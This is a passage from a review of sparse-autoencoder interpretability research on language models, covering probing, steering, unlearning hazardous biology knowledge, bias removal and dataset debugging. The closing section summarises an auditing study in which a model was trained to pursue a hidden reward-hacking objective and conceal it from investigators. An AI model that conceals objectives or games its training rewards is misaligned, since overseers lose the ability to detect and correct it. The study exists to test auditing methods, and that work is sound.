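However, this task could hardly have shown an advantage for SAEs, because the linear probe scored 0.999 and an SAE probe could at best tie. The gap is still informative, since coming close would have counted in favour of SAEs. But ordinary probes detected harmful intent easily, and the expected advantage of SAEs would only show on a task where ordinary probes overfit. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research on detecting deception in which linear probes also beat SAE probes.

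### Reading the whole prompt

Anthropic's interpretability team had reported a better result for SAEs in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test sets included both other synthetic prompts and human-written ones. The baseline was logistic regression on raw activations.

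The result depended on how the probes combined information across a prompt. They used either the latents on the last token only or max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, so a latent for a dangerous pathogen counts even if the pathogen appears only in the first sentence. With max-pooling, SAE probes did as well as or slightly better than the raw-activation baseline on synthetic prompts, but slightly worse on prompts written by people.

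The largest difference came on synthetic prompts that the team had translated into other languages or converted to encodings such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. The SAE probe had an AUC of 0.96 on these prompts and the ordinary probe 0.90. A classifier that can read many latents from the whole prompt doesn't fail just because one of them responds only to English, so this result is compatible with the living-room result, which used a different probe. The SAE was also trained on a large amount of extra biology text, which improved the SAE probes on most of the test sets. The ordinary probe had no comparable way to learn from unlabelled text.

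Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the part of each activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. It performed about as well as the classifiers trained on latents or raw activations. They did not investigate why, but suggested that shrinkage from the L1 penalty leaves a trace of every active latent in the error. A small error can therefore still contain nearly all the information useful to a probe. Where the latents did worse than raw activations, adding the error to the probe's input eliminated the difference.

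Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline was too weak. The Anthropic team had max-pooled the raw activations too, taking the highest value of each coordinate separately. That makes sense for latents, which are supposed to have a meaning of their own. A single coordinate of the residual stream usually has none, so the result combines unrelated values from different tokens. A better baseline learns which tokens to read:

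$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation on token $t$. The probe learns two vectors, $v$ for what to look for and $q$ for where to look. The weights $a_t$ add up to 1, so if $q$ gives a high weight to the sentence that names the pathogen, the rest of the prompt hardly affects the score.

When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use max-pooling and the baselines still read only the last token, SAE probes won on 19.6%. When the researchers added the better baseline and allowed both kinds of probe to use either pooling or the last token, the figure fell to 8.7%. The paper describes a random sample of 60 datasets, but these percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the changes between comparisons amount to only eight and five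 datasets. Still, more than half of the apparent gain from pooling came from letting only the SAE probes read the whole prompt.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, gave SAEs the same kind of advantage. They added up each latent's values over the whole prompt, set each total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on all the latents at once. The tasks were detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. One baseline was a linear probe on the last token. The other was TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones, so it uses the whole text but not the language model.

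The SAE probes usually beat both baselines. On toxic text, their F1 scores were between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the last-token probe. When Gallifant and colleagues trained on English and tested on other languages, F1 fell by 15% to 20%. Their comparison of ways to select latents is harder to interpret, because they recommend using all the latents, which gave the highest scores, but report that small sets had a higher average score and varied less.

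Without a baseline that uses the model's activations across the whole prompt, we can't tell from these results whether the SAE or the extra tokens helped. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the conversion to ones and zeros in their own pooled experiment, and it made SAE probes worse. However, they took each latent's highest value instead of the sum and used only 128 latents, so this was not an exact replication.

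### From synthetic messages to real ones

The strongest positive result comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, an October 2025 report by the interpretability company Goodfire on work for a customer, the Japanese internet company Rakuten. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, the developers could train their classifier only on synthetic messages, but it had to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

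Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and compared several classifiers that label each token. On real messages, the SAE probe found more of the personal information than probes on raw activations did. Attention probes are close to the stronger baseline that Kantamneni and colleagues used, and the SAE probe beat them too, even after Goodfire tried many settings and several variants. The weak-baseline objection therefore has less force here than against the earlier results. SAE probes also had the advantage when Goodfire corrupted some of the training labels.

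Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on the same synthetic data. The SAE probe matched DeBERTa at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal information, but DeBERTa did better when finding at least half of a piece was enough to count. Rakuten still deployed the SAE probes. Goodfire argues that a company already running Llama alongside its main model can add more probes at almost no cost, while a fine-tuned model needs more training for each new task.

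Goodfire was surprised by the result and offers several possible explanations. The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier studies. The task labels individual tokens instead of whole prompts. The SAE was also smaller relative to the model than most earlier ones, which may have reduced feature splitting. Language probably matters too, because on English alone the SAE probe did not beat the ordinary one. None of these explanations has decisive support yet, and outsiders can't easily repeat the test because it used a company's private messages.

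SAE probes have also done well on images. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compares linear classifiers on SAE latents with those on the original outputs of several image models. On images unlike the training set, the latents gave higher accuracy, except with the older ResNet model. SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty gave accuracy similar to that of the original outputs, which suggests that sparsity caused the gain. The researchers speculate that training the SAE on the same image collection made the classes easier to separate.

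Ordinary probes may also have weaknesses that these tasks do not reveal. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines new combinations of familiar concepts when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In its toy example with three concepts, the training data pair the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Linear probes can fail on such combinations, and in the example an SAE fails on the missing pair even when trained on the true concepts. Sparse coding, which searches for the best code for each activation instead of computing it in one step with an encoder, recovers all three.

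The encoder may therefore be a reason for poor transfer. But changing only the encoder may not help existing SAEs much, because Engels and colleagues' search for better codes, described earlier, reduced the unexplained variance only slightly.

### Better reconstruction without better probes

Designers have mostly chosen newer SAE designs for a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, so these designs should make better probes if reconstruction error is a good guide to usefulness. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU SAE to Matryoshka, all with 16,000 latents and trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. With 16 latents per probe and plenty of data, newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. The results under the harder conditions looked similar.

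In *Takeaways*, Kantamneni and Engels conclude that reconstruction error may not be a great proxy for the tasks people care about. The image study's results are consistent with this. Its TopK SAEs reconstructed unfamiliar images well, but the choice of SAE design made little difference to classification.

The lack of a significant trend doesn't show that the designs are equally good. Scores differ far more between datasets than between designs, which makes a small improvement in the average hard to detect. In Chanin's audit, the same 113 tasks were precise enough to reveal small differences between particular SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues can, however, rule out a large improvement in probing to match the progress in reconstruction.

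Sparsity did not help as hoped either. With 1,024 training examples, SAEs with more active latents per token made better probes, while dictionary width hardly mattered. On almost every dataset, accuracy also kept rising as the probe used more latents, usually without leveling off after the first few. If each concept had its own latent, most of the benefit should have come from those first few.

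## Changing behaviour: steering, unlearning and bias removal

A probe only has to read information present in an activation. Changing a model's behaviour is harder because the latents must also affect something the model uses. Suppose a "harmful request" latent fires on most dangerous prompts, but the model's refusals depend on a different direction. The latent would be a good classifier, yet forcing it to a high value would not produce refusals. Steering also depends on the latent's decoder direction, which detection doesn't use.

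### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured detection and steering on the same concepts, using 500 for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from labels that an automated pipeline had given to *Gemma Scope* latents, so every concept came with a latent.

In the steering test, the model receives an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem, and has to work a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge into its answer. Another language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept ($c$), how well it relates to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

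$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. An answer that only repeats the bridge's name gets 0 for fluency and therefore 0 overall. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions, used five of them to choose the best strength, and reported the score on the other five.

SAE steering adds the latent's direction to the activation. Difference-in-means uses labelled texts and adds the average activation on those with the concept minus the average on those without it. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept. The table also shows a linear probe whose weights served as the steering direction, and ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction for both detection and steering. All scores are averages over the four layers.

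| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored highest by a wide margin, rising from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one. Difference-in-means beat SAEs mainly at the earlier layer of each model, and the two were close at the later layer. Methods that detected concepts well did not necessarily steer well. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs, and choosing the SAE latent that best detected the concept did not improve steering.

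The comparison disadvantaged SAEs when the pipeline had given a latent the wrong label. Wu and colleagues then scored the SAE on a concept the latent never represented, while the supervised methods learned from texts written to fit the label. They accept that poor labels explain part of the result, since the pipeline favours single words over abstract ideas. But the supervised methods needed only 144 synthetic texts per concept, which cost less than a cent, so a practitioner who can name a concept has little reason to rely on a doubtful label.

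### Choosing latents by their effect

The main reply to AxBench is that researchers had been choosing the wrong latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish latents that respond to words in the input from latents that make the model produce certain words. They project a latent's direction onto the vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it promotes most. The latent's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are among those 20.

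For the output score, they run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", while forcing the latent to a high value. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest in the model's prediction. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

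The score is close to 1 if steering makes one of the latent's own tokens almost certain to come next.

One latent at layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. A label based on the text that activates that latent would probably have missed its effect on the output. In random samples from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few latents scored high on both measures. High input scores were typical of early layers, and high output scores were typical of late ones.

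Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeated with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, reported by Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

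They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it appeared before they applied the filter. At layer 31, about three quarters of the gain came from repeating the test, which they did with a different judge and different instructions. They did not rerun the other methods, whose scores might also have risen.

AxBench has one latent per concept, so filtering out a latent also removes its concept from the average, while the scores for ReFT-r1 and prompting still cover every concept. A higher average doesn't help someone who needs a concept whose only latent was removed. Still, the output score did identify latents that steer better, and computing it requires no labelled data.

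Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels instead. They matched latents to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each pair, they compared how often the latent fired in a post with whether the post had the tag. They kept the 50 best matches after removing rare tags and latents with very low output scores. These latents steered Gemma 2 9B less well than prompting did, but on several of the 11 forums used, their scores were about the same as the published AxBench score for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights.

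A different judge or set of instructions is unlikely to explain this gain, because 100 random latents with their original labels scored about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported. But prompting also did better with the new labels, so these probably described easier concepts, and the LoRA score comes from the old labels. Removing the output score from the selection lowered performance only modestly, which suggests that label quality matters more than Arad and colleagues' results imply. Finding 50 good matches in SAEs with about 131,000 latents doesn't mean that an arbitrary concept will have one.

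Other work suggests that choosing one latent by its correlation with a behaviour is often a mistake. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents with the highest correlations were not the best set for steering. Latents whose directions resembled a probe's direction worked about as well, so if an SAE has split a concept, steering may require several latents together. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first filtered out latents with almost no effect on the output. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the remaining latents at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 failed to respond at the strongest setting tested. A late layer may have more latents that promote particular words, as Arad and colleagues found, but many latents there need very strong steering.

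Reconstruction error can't account for any of these differences. In Arad and colleagues' experiment at layer 20, the steering score nearly doubled when they changed which latents they counted, although the SAE and its error stayed the same. A low steering score may therefore reflect the choice of latents more than the quality of the SAE.

### Unlearning by negative values

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested unlearning with SAEs on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark for hazardous biological knowledge. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2B and the newer Gemma 2 2B. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for Gemma 2B.

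They selected latents that fired often on text related to the benchmark and rarely on Wikipedia text. Setting such latents to zero didn't work, so they forced each one to a negative value, $-c$, on every token where it fired. If its normal value on a token is $f_i$, the activation changes by

$$\Delta x = -(f_i + c)\,d_i$$

With $f_i = 5$ and $c = 20$, this moves the activation five times as far as setting the latent to zero.

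In a case study with one latent and one question, setting the latent to values between 0 and −5 had almost no effect on Gemma 2B. At about −20, the model chose a wrong answer with a probability above 0.99. It answered incorrectly in 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer choices, which is close to what guessing would produce. But a model that had lost the knowledge should spread its probability across the choices instead of strongly favouring one. Farrell and colleagues leave open whether such an edit destroys information or replaces it with something false.

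They measured side effects by accuracy on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, from the general knowledge test MMLU, and by the increase in next-token loss on 50,000 tokens of web text. They compared SAEs with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text while preserving them on ordinary text. On Gemma 2 2B, both methods could reduce WMDP-Bio accuracy by similar amounts. The SAE method lowered MMLU accuracy more but seemed to increase the loss on web text less. Someone who checked only the loss on web text would have preferred the SAE method and missed the damage to other subjects.

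Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the latents' directions mattered. They used the original latents to decide when to intervene, but pushed the activation along the directions of randomly chosen latents. On Gemma 2 2B, unlearning became much weaker and the loss rose more, so the original directions contributed. On Gemma 2B, the random directions worked just as well, so the selected latents may have served only to detect the topic, and any large push may have been enough to disrupt the answer.

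The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without the edit can still access the knowledge. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve greatly before the method could compete with fine-tuning. Smith and colleagues note that SAEBench made the experiment one of its metrics, so later SAEs could be scored on the same problem. They also mention more encouraging results on unlearning in image-generating models. Work on language models has continued in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

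### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Bias removal gives human understanding of the latents a larger role. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced SHIFT, the method behind SCR, and tried it on the same kind of biased classifier of professors and nurses, trained on activations from Pythia-70M. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's predictions.
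2. Read the text on which the most influential latents fire, and judge whether each is relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still at zero.

Testing every latent separately would take too long, so the first step uses an approximation. If $m$ is a measure of the classifier's performance on a text, the effect of setting latent $i$ to zero is roughly

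$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,(0 - f_i)$$

For better accuracy, Marks and colleagues combined gradients from ten points between the latent's normal value and zero.

On balanced data, SHIFT raised accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5% and lowered accuracy on gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Retraining raised accuracy on profession to 93.1%, about the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data.

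A much simpler method did as well. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post online by March 2025, describes deleting pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and training an ordinary probe on what remained. The post also divides the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues had removed into 10 from the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each token but not yet processed its context, and 45 from later in the model. In the table, the worst group is whichever of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses the classifier does worst on.

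| Method | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, 45 later latents only | 84% | 58.5% |
| SHIFT, 10 embedding latents only | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| SHIFT, all 55 latents | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The result for word deletion comes from a probe on layer 1. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, word deletion reached only 86.5%, so SHIFT with retraining was better there. But a practitioner can choose the layer, and deleting words doesn't require an SAE. The ten embedding latents also accounted for most of SHIFT's effect by themselves, so SHIFT may have succeeded largely by deleting words indirectly. If so, it could fail in the same cases as word deletion.

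Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. But he maintained that once someone knows about the misleading cue, SHIFT can remove it without labelled data that separate the cue from the intended concept. Most other methods need such data, in this case biographies of female professors and male nurses. The only other exception he knew of was a concept bottleneck, which restricts a classifier to concepts that people can name. A version of it in the original paper reached 83.3% on profession.

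Word deletion doesn't need those labels either, but it needs a list of words that carry the cue. No such list exists for some of the distinctions Marks has in mind, such as whether a model gives the answer it thinks is correct or the answer it expects the person to believe. In ordinary training data, the two may nearly always agree. Another commenter doubted that this problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. Nobody has settled this by testing SHIFT on such a case. The profession task can't settle it, because data that separate the cue from the profession exist and the cue consists mostly of pronouns.

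### Keeping regular expressions out of code

SAEs succeeded more clearly on a coding task from December 2024. Karvonen and three colleagues at the company Tilde Research wanted to stop Llama 3.1 8B from using regular expressions, compact patterns for searching text, when it wrote code. According to *sieve coding*, Tilde Research's public release of the project's SAEs, training them on a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions took about nine hours on one A100 processor or the equivalent. Wu and colleagues, who criticise SAE steering elsewhere, cite the study as finding that SAEs gave the best available trade-off between suppressing regular expressions and preserving the model's other abilities.

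In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks gives two reasons for the success: good data for training a regular-expression detector were hard to get, and steering with SAE latents had fewer side effects than the baselines. He finds the first reason a little surprising, because collecting the data seems annoying rather than impossible, and guesses that someone skilled at generating synthetic data could train a probe that beats the SAEs. He still thinks that saving this work counts in favour of SAEs.

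Smith and colleagues consider the case niche, since "is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an SAE probably captures easily. Regular expressions are also easy to detect in finished code, so a developer could discard any program that contains one and ask for another, although this takes extra computation and the model may keep using them. The result is good evidence that SAEs can be useful when the concept is simple and labels are inconvenient to collect, but it provides little evidence that they would help with concepts like harmful intent, which might not have a similar latent.

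### Whether the latents match the model's features

Steering with a latent can change behaviour even if the latent doesn't match anything the model normally uses. An SAE's encoder never produces negative values, so setting a latent to −20 puts the activation in a state that no ordinary input would create through that latent. Jørgensen and Hansen held latents at values from 100 to 575 on every token, including the first. They argue that successful steering confirms a latent's label, because it is a causal experiment and doesn't depend on quirks of the texts used for labelling. But it only confirms what the direction does at that strength, not that the model relies on the same direction when it writes about baseball without steering. The random directions that worked on Gemma 2B show that strong steering can succeed for reasons unrelated to the direction's meaning.

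A failure to steer is also ambiguous. The "primary" latent couldn't steer the model's topic, but it may still match a real property of the input that later layers use for something else, such as identifying which noun "primary" describes. Nor is prompting's better performance in AxBench evidence against the latents, because a prompt can work well whether or not the SAE has found the model's features.

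SHIFT comes closer to testing whether latents' labels match their effects, because setting a latent to zero removes only what was already there. People predicted from the labels that removing certain latents would make a classifier rely less on gender, and it did. But the classifier was a probe trained on Pythia's activations, so the experiment changed the information available to the probe, not the text Pythia would generate. Much of the effect also came from latents for individual words, which are present in the input before the model computes anything. A stricter test would choose latents by their labels, keep their activations within the normal range, and compare the effect on the model's own output with the effect of random changes of the same size. It would also use a concept that no list of words can capture.

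## Finding what nobody specified: data debugging and model auditing

Steering, unlearning and bias removal begin with a concept that someone has already named. SAEs learn their latents without labels, so people also use them to find things they hadn't thought to look for, such as a flaw in a dataset or a behavior that a model learned in training. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are most useful for this kind of discovery, and that their poor results on probing and steering are no reason to doubt it.

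### Known and unknown concepts

The distinction depends on whether a concept is the task's input or its output. Detecting whether a text mentions dogs and making a model less sycophantic both take a concept as input, while finding which concepts predict how many people click on a headline produces concepts as output. Those concepts may already be familiar. A researcher knows what surprise is but may not know that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks, and Peng and colleagues would count surprise as an unknown concept in that case.

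They think SAEs do worse than probing and prompting on known concepts because SAEs discard information that ordinary probes can use, and because developers train chat models to follow instructions, which makes prompting good at steering them. But unlike probing and prompting, an SAE produces a list of thousands of candidate concepts, from which a researcher can pick those that meet some criterion.

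Discovery also works with latents that would make poor classifiers. A latent may miss many cases, for instance because of absorption, but it only has to suggest the right idea. Once a researcher suspects that surprise attracts clicks, they can label the headlines for surprise directly and test the idea without the SAE. A wrong suggestion will then fail the test. But if no latent corresponds to a concept, nobody tests that concept, and the procedure doesn't reveal the omission.

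Labelled benchmarks can't measure this use of SAEs, because a latent for something the evaluators didn't list in advance doesn't raise the score, even if it would have exposed a serious problem. Evaluators can instead plant a pattern in some data or a behaviour in a model, give the data or model to an investigator who doesn't know what was planted, and count how often the investigator finds it.

The distinction doesn't exactly match the record of successes and failures. SAEs did well on some known concepts, including personal information in Rakuten's messages and regular expressions in code. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may become more competitive on others. For some of the discoveries described below, a simpler method found the same thing. Peng and Movva also developed the method behind one of the two main successes their paper cites, so they are partly defending their own work.

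### Flaws in datasets

Smith and colleagues made one such discovery by accident while studying harmful prompts. In an early version of the experiment, they took the harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset and the harmful ones from HarmBench. One of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the data and found that Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. A classifier could therefore have scored well by using punctuation.

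They did not test whether an ordinary probe would have led them to the same flaw. They doubt they would have noticed it with linear probes alone unless they had also read the data, but think they could plausibly have found it without SAEs given more time. If they had not removed the flaw, the ordinary probe that later beat the SAEs would presumably have learned it and done worse on new kinds of prompt.

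Kantamneni and colleagues found a different kind of flaw in CoLA, a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Latent 369585, from an SAE with a million latents, seemed to fire on ungrammatical text and had an AUC of 0.76 as a classifier. When it fired on a sentence that CoLA labelled grammatical, the sentence often looked wrong to the researchers too. They had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from CoLA's label 25% of the time. Some of these differences may be the language models' mistakes, since native speakers in an earlier check disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

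An ordinary probe also revealed this flaw. Most of the sentences it classified as ungrammatical despite their labels were ungrammatical. The latent did much better than the probe on the sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA, but that comparison favours any classifier that fits the labels badly. Being right about those sentences means disagreeing with their labels, so a classifier that reproduced every label would score 0%, and tossing a coin would score 50%. The latent and the probe were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

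Kantamneni and colleagues also examined a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. Latent 105150 separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, and the classifiers used only the last token. When the researchers ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation, which suggests it had the same flaw.

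In both cases the researchers found the flaw with an SAE and tried the probe afterwards, when they knew what to look for. Someone who started with the probe might not have thought to run it over millions of tokens of unrelated text. With the SAE, much of this work was already done, because the public website Neuronpedia lists the latents with descriptions and examples. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that a probe gives a single direction, which reveals only the most important cue, whereas separate latents can reveal several.

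The descriptions can also mislead. For a task about Italy, the best latent had an AUC of 0.989 and fired on Italian concepts, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone who trusted that description would have looked for a flaw that the dataset didn't have.

### Explaining differences between collections of text

Social scientists often have a large set of texts and an outcome for each, such as a star rating, and want to know what in the texts predicts the outcome. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, developed HypotheSAEs for this. They train an SAE on text embeddings instead of on activations at each token. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a whole text. A regression with an L1 penalty then selects the latents that best predict the outcome. For each selected latent, a language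 model compares texts on which it fires strongly with texts on which it fires weakly, and describes the difference as a hypothesis.

The method selects latents, but the researcher wants a description that predicts the outcome. Movva and colleagues prove a bound that connects the two. Let $Y$ be an outcome between 0 and 1. Let $Z$ be 1 when the latent fires on a text, and let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the text fits the description. The predictive strength of the latent is the difference in average outcome,

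$$S(Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|$$

and the strength of the description, $S(\hat{Z})$, satisfies

$$S(\hat{Z}) \;\geq\; S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\, \Pr[Z=0])}$$

where precision and recall measure how well the description matches the latent's firing.

Suppose a latent fires on 10% of speeches in Congress, and Republicans gave 65% of those speeches and 45% of the others, a difference of 0.20. If the description also fits 10% of speeches and has a precision and recall of 0.95, the bound guarantees a difference of at least $0.20 - 0.05/0.9$, or about 0.14. With a precision and recall of 0.8, the bound falls below zero, so it no longer rules out there being no difference, although the description might still predict party well. The bound helps only when descriptions are very accurate. Movva and colleagues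 generate several descriptions of each latent and keep the one that best predicts which texts activate it strongly.

HypotheSAEs generated 60 hypotheses from Yelp restaurant reviews, speeches in Congress, and pairs of headlines that a news site had tried out for the same article. Of these, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of the three baselines. One was that headlines mentioning surprise or shock attract more clicks, and another was that headlines containing a question for the reader attract fewer. In another test, the outcome depended on whether a text belonged to one of several chosen topics, which were hidden from the methods. HypotheSAEs recovered these topics better than the baselines did, by at least 0.06 in F1.

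Movva and colleagues also report that their method was more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely on language models throughout. One pass through the SAE computes every latent's value for a text, while a language model needs a separate call to check each concept. Their method cost about as much as BERTopic, a standard tool that sorts texts into topics.

These are good results for finding patterns in text, but they don't show that SAEs reveal how a language model works, because the latents describe embeddings and the hypotheses are about readers, voters or customers. The latents are also selected only for predicting the outcome, so a pattern may have an uninteresting cause. A follow-up, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (June 2026), changes the selection step to account for other variables that the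 researcher names. For example, someone studying speeches could look for differences between the parties that remain after accounting for the year.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, also used an SAE to study text, but theirs was trained on a language model's activations. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each document, and the researchers record the highest value that each of the SAE's 65,536 latents reaches in it. The documents can come from any source, including other language models. To compare two collections, the researchers calculate the share of documents in each collection on which each latent fires, then look at the latents whose shares differ most.

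Jiang and colleagues used an SAE to compare Grok-4's answers with those of nine other leading models. The results suggested that Grok-4 more often clarifies ambiguous questions, and a language model acting as judge confirmed a difference of 20 percentage points. The baselines asked a language model to propose differences between pairs of answers, then summarised or grouped its proposals. On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences, and the baselines used two to eight times as many tokens. The token count leaves out the training of the SAE, which Goodfire had already done. Jiang and colleagues mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash because it was cheap, and a stronger model might have found more.

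The same latents can reveal unexpected associations within a collection. For latents $i$ and $j$, let $p(i)$ and $p(j)$ be the shares of documents on which each fires, and $p(i,j)$ the share on which both do. The researchers score each pair by its normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

The score is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they only ever fire together. Suppose that, of 1,000 documents, 10 are in Croatian and 20 contain emojis, including all 10 Croatian ones. The score is then $\log 50 / \log 100$, or about 0.85. The researchers discard pairs with similar descriptions, such as "dog" and "pet", because they would be expected to occur together.

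Jiang and colleagues tested this by adding ten texts with odd associations, such as Croatian with many emojis and baseball rules explained in slang, to 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the planted associations, while a language model that read the whole collection found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

They then found a real association in the data used to train Tulu-3, an open language model. Latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts tended to occur with latents for "hope" in the responses. These responses contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which the language-model baseline had missed. Jiang and colleagues tested Tulu-3 on new prompts they had written and found that it had learned to use the phrase. Questions with several parts and a named character triggered it, sometimes even when they were about coding. Llama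 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares Tulu-3's base model, never used the phrase.

This is one of the better examples of discovery with an SAE because the researchers confirmed the finding from the model's own answers, without relying on the latents. The developers had told the model that wrote the training data to include the phrase, though they may not have meant Tulu-3 to learn it. Counting repeated phrases in the responses might also have found it, and would be a tougher baseline here than having a language model read samples.

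Jiang and colleagues also had some success with known concepts. They searched for documents with a given property, such as "model stuck in repetitive loop". Ordinary embeddings returned a document about repetitive loops, while the SAE returned one in which a model was stuck in a loop. Across six collections, the SAE generally matched or beat the baselines. Because the user named the property in advance, the advantage came from what the latents describe, not from discovery.

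### Hidden objectives and planted behaviours

Auditing a model means looking for unwanted behaviour without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and others set this up as a game. They gave a language model a hidden objective related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers) and trained it to conceal the objective. Four teams who had not been told the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

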